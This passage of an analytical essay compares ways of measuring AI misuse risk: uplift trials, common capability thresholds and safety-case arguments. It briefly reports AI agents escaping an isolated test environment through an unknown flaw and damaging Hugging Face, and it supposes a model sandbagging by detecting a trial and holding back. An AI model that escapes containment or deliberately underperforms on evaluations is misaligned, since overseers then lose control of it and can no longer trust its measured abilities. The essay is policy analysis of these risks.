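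Vaccaro and colleagues rightly want trials to guard mainly against missed dangers. A developer should have to show that the effect falls within limits set in advance, because a trial that finds no significant difference doesn't establish that a model is safe. But a fivefold uplift, their example of the smallest effect worth worrying about, seems far too high. The plausible range in the laboratory trial went up to 2.62, so the models would have passed with a limit of 5, even though AI might have more than doubled a novice's chance of success. If people succeed 25% of the time without AI, the ratio can't exceed 4 even if the model makes success certain.

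If people can't do the task at all without the model, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of an entirely new ability that deserves the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, though, an infinite ratio could easily be due to chance. If each group has 50 people, and each person has a 1% chance of success with or without the model, the chance that someone succeeds with the model while nobody succeeds without it is about 24%.

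When an attacker directs an agent, the most useful part of the design is testing the model alone. If the agent does equally well with and without a novice, $S$ is 1 and the novice adds nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues also want evaluators to vary the model's tools and computing budget, which matters a lot for agents. But the ratio for a single assigned task doesn't measure how many more attacks the agent makes possible.

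Uplift studies don't address an AI that acts without a user. Testing the model alone would show whether it can do an assigned task, but not whether it would try something without being told to.

Because trials are slow, Vaccaro and colleagues also propose predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. Developers would run new trials as spot checks, or when the prediction exceeds a set limit. The idea is attractive, but there is very little data for fitting such a formula. Their review lists nine evaluations, which together yield only nine uplift ratios on several different tasks. A formula fitted to chatbot trials would probably also have missed the jump in ability when agents took over the work.

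### Criteria for a comparable trial

Published ratios can differ even for the same model. According to the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a statistically significant ratio of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon. A later Anthropic report gave the same model a ratio of 1.5 on a task with the same description, and that result was not significant.

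Gupta and colleagues try to prevent such confusion with their Threshold Exceedance Criteria, which turn the wording of safety frameworks into rules that researchers set before a trial. The rules for participants include a minimum and maximum level of education in the relevant science. Those for the threat specify which stages of an attack a plan must cover and require a scenario with at least 100 casualties. Others specify how good the model's instructions must be and how much the model must improve the plans.

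In a trial of an unreleased Amazon model, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used the model from the start, another never used it, and a third wrote plans without it, then used it to revise them the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

To count as "material", an improvement had to be statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. It also had to equal at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filters, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a retest.

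The standard is clear but has odd consequences. If experts thought a plan's chance of causing mass casualties had risen from 1% to 10%, that nine-point rise would be too small to count, even though the chance would be ten times as high. A rise from 60% to 70% could count. Vaccaro and colleagues' ratio would rank the first rise higher, at 10 compared with 1.17 for the second.

Requiring improvement in both kinds of plan also makes it easier to miss a danger, since an attacker needs only one of them. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so the improvement in revised plans may come partly from a second day of work.

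Some of the criteria transfer easily to hacking. RAND already sorted its participants by skill, and attack stages are at least as well defined in hacking as in biology. Gupta and colleagues compare a plan's estimated chance of success with the historical record, which should work better for cybercrime because there are far more cases. Experts would have less to grade, since a computer can check whether a break-in succeeded. The casualty minimum would need a replacement, such as financial damage for hacking, but nobody has agreed on one for persuasion.

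The criteria for instructions don't transfer to agents. One of them counts a conversation as instructional if the model uses at least one word from a list of instructional terms, such as "steps", and one from a list of scientific terms, such as "gram". A cake recipe could meet this criterion, and between 96% and 98% of the model-assisted plans in each domain did. An agent that broke into a network without saying anything might not meet it, and since Gupta and colleagues require a model to exceed every criterion for its help to count as uplift, a literal reading would find no uplift from that agent. The criteria are even less useful for an AI acting against its developer's wishes, because the researchers assign the motive and the target.

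### Common thresholds for every developer

Anterola and colleagues use uplift in only one of the three areas they cover. For cyber, their lowest threshold is whether a model can complete AISI's 32-step network attack at least once with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. Two models announced in April 2026 did so. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10 at first and 6 of 10 in a later evaluation. OpenAI applied its High safeguards to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic had no cyber threshold and so could decide for itself how to handle Mythos Preview. A common threshold would have required both companies to strengthen their safeguards.

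Anterola and colleagues would require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, to avoid relying on one lucky run. But with the method they chose (Clopper–Pearson), a single success is enough to put the lower end above zero. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50.

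This threshold suits cases where an attacker directs an agent, and it also gives some idea of what a misaligned AI could do. It would miss a chatbot that coaches novices well but can't finish an attack itself. Its main advantage is that an outside evaluator can test it the same way for every company.

Anterola and colleagues found no workable threshold for biology. No existing test is hard enough for the latest models, validated by several organisations and broad enough to cover a whole attack. Their provisional design combines experts' estimates for each stage of an attack with a simulation, much like SaferAI's cyber model. It would trigger safeguards if the 90th percentile of the simulated uplift ratios were above a set level. If that level were 2, a one-in-ten chance of doubling an attacker's success would be enough. The gains would have to come mainly from the stages that now hold attackers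 back, since better planning achieves little if the physical work still fails.

A cutoff of 2 has already proved hard to apply. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials gave ratios of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just below the limit of 2 it had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the ratios had no confidence intervals, so these differences could easily be noise. Opus 4.6 might also have detected the trial and given less help than it could. Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice requires a safety margin for this kind of uncertainty, and that companies often leave one out.

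For AI research, the proposed threshold is progress at five times the usual rate for at least three months. Anterola and colleagues chose it because it gives the same extra progress as Anthropic's threshold of double the usual rate for a year:

$$(5-1) \times 3 = (2-1) \times 12 = 12 \text{ extra months of progress}$$

But a company that doubled its pace for three years would gain 36 extra months of progress without ever reaching five times the usual rate. Anthropic may be on such a path. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic says it has met its own threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. METR estimates Anthropic's pace at 1.9 times the earlier rate, still far below five. The proposed common threshold would therefore give a much later warning than Anthropic's own.

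### An argument in place of a threshold

An uplift figure alone cannot show whether a risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. An uplift ratio of 2 would leave a risk of 1 in 4 million broadly acceptable but make a risk of 1 in 15,000 unacceptable.

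Ziosi and colleagues treat uplift studies as one source of evidence alongside capability tests, incident reports and data on how people use the models. They don't recommend a way to combine these sources, and they consider it an open question whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. Developers measure added risk against different baselines, so their results are hard to compare or add up.

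One way to combine the evidence is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, which is common in other hazardous industries. Anthropic moved in this direction in February 2026. Its earlier policy set out the safeguards required at each level of ability and committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put them in place. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the new version dropped this commitment and recommended that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. One of Anthropic's reasons was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since that would trigger costly safeguards or a pause.

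Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives an example of such an argument for an AI acting against its developer's wishes. Its eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. This is the only one of the four approaches that deals directly with a misaligned AI, because the argument can include evidence about propensity and monitoring as well as ability.

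The usual objection is that outsiders can check a threshold much more easily than an argument. Anthropic claims that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and that if it exists, mitigation of catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely". Two readers could accept this argument and still disagree ninefold about the risk. One might take the phrases to mean 1% and 75%, which leaves a 0.25% chance of unmitigated harm, while the other might take them to mean 5% and 55%, which leaves 2.25%.

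Williams and Freund add that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so it is in effect "grading its own homework". They still came to view the new policy fairly positively, partly because the reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is more critical. He describes flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle and says the change broke promises people had relied on for important decisions.

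The objection is right about precise thresholds, but many existing thresholds are imprecise. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 passed even its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic said the wording of the higher threshold, read literally, would cover many existing models. Outsiders with enough access can also check an argument, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research and disagreed with part of them.

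Flexibility can also lead to more caution. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November the company announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. It had dropped its commitment to pause nine months earlier. But without a published rule, outsiders have little basis for judging when the pause should end.

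A more serious weakness is that a safety case can't rule out dangers nobody has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues warn that it may therefore create a false sense of safety, especially for a technology that changes as fast as AI. OpenAI could have truthfully argued in June 2026 that its test environment had no direct internet access, but the agents got out through a flaw nobody knew about.

### Is novice uplift the wrong target?

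Some recent criticism concerns who takes part in the trials. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' lack of laboratory experience, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. If this is right, a trial in which complete beginners fail is little reassurance about the many people who have those skills.

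Anterola and colleagues similarly complain that many evaluations test help for novices but few test help for experts. Suppose a model raises the chance of a successful attack from 20% to 30% for each of five expert teams, and from 0.01% to 0.05% for each of 1,000 novices. The uplift ratio is only 1.5 for the experts and 5 for the novices, but the experts account for 0.5 extra expected successful attacks and the novices for 0.4. A developer that tested only novices would miss more than half of the added risk.

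Turner's *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) examines the gap between what biosecurity evaluations measure and an estimate of real-world risk. Human trials narrow this gap. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts that such trials would be the strongest evidence of AI-enabled biological risk, but argues that cheaper evaluations are still important, even though they provide weaker evidence.

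The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues, which traced some of the novices' failures to bad advice, shows how uplift trials and direct tests of a model can work together. Evaluators can put the novices' questions to each new model within hours. If the advice improves, they have a specific reason to run another trial.

### A narrower role for uplift

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats misuse and misalignment as distinct mechanisms that can occur together. Uplift applies to misuse, where a person supplies the harmful goal and the baseline is what that person could do without AI.

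Uplift should therefore remain the main measure for people who use AI as an adviser, and for experts working with agents on tasks that neither can do alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' three conditions are the best available design for uplift trials, but the limit should be much lower than fivefold, and the trials should specify the participants and attack stages, as Gupta and colleagues recommend. Where an agent can do the whole job, a fixed test of the agent is cheaper and easier to compare between companies, although developers still need to estimate who could get access and how many attacks they would make. Assessing the risk from a misaligned AI requires a reasoned argument, because no single test covers its abilities, its propensities and the safeguards around it.

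Thresholds and arguments also work better together. A threshold can determine when a developer must produce an argument, so that the developer can't put it off. Outside reviewers with access to the evidence can then judge whether the argument is good enough. The threshold should apply as soon as a company trains a model. Anterola and colleagues intend their cyber threshold to work this way, whereas most uplift trials inform release decisions. OpenAI never planned to release the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Since GPT-5.5 had already completed the simulated network attack in April, the prototype would very probably have crossed the threshold too. OpenAI would then have had to explain, before running the tests, what would stop the agents if the isolation failed.
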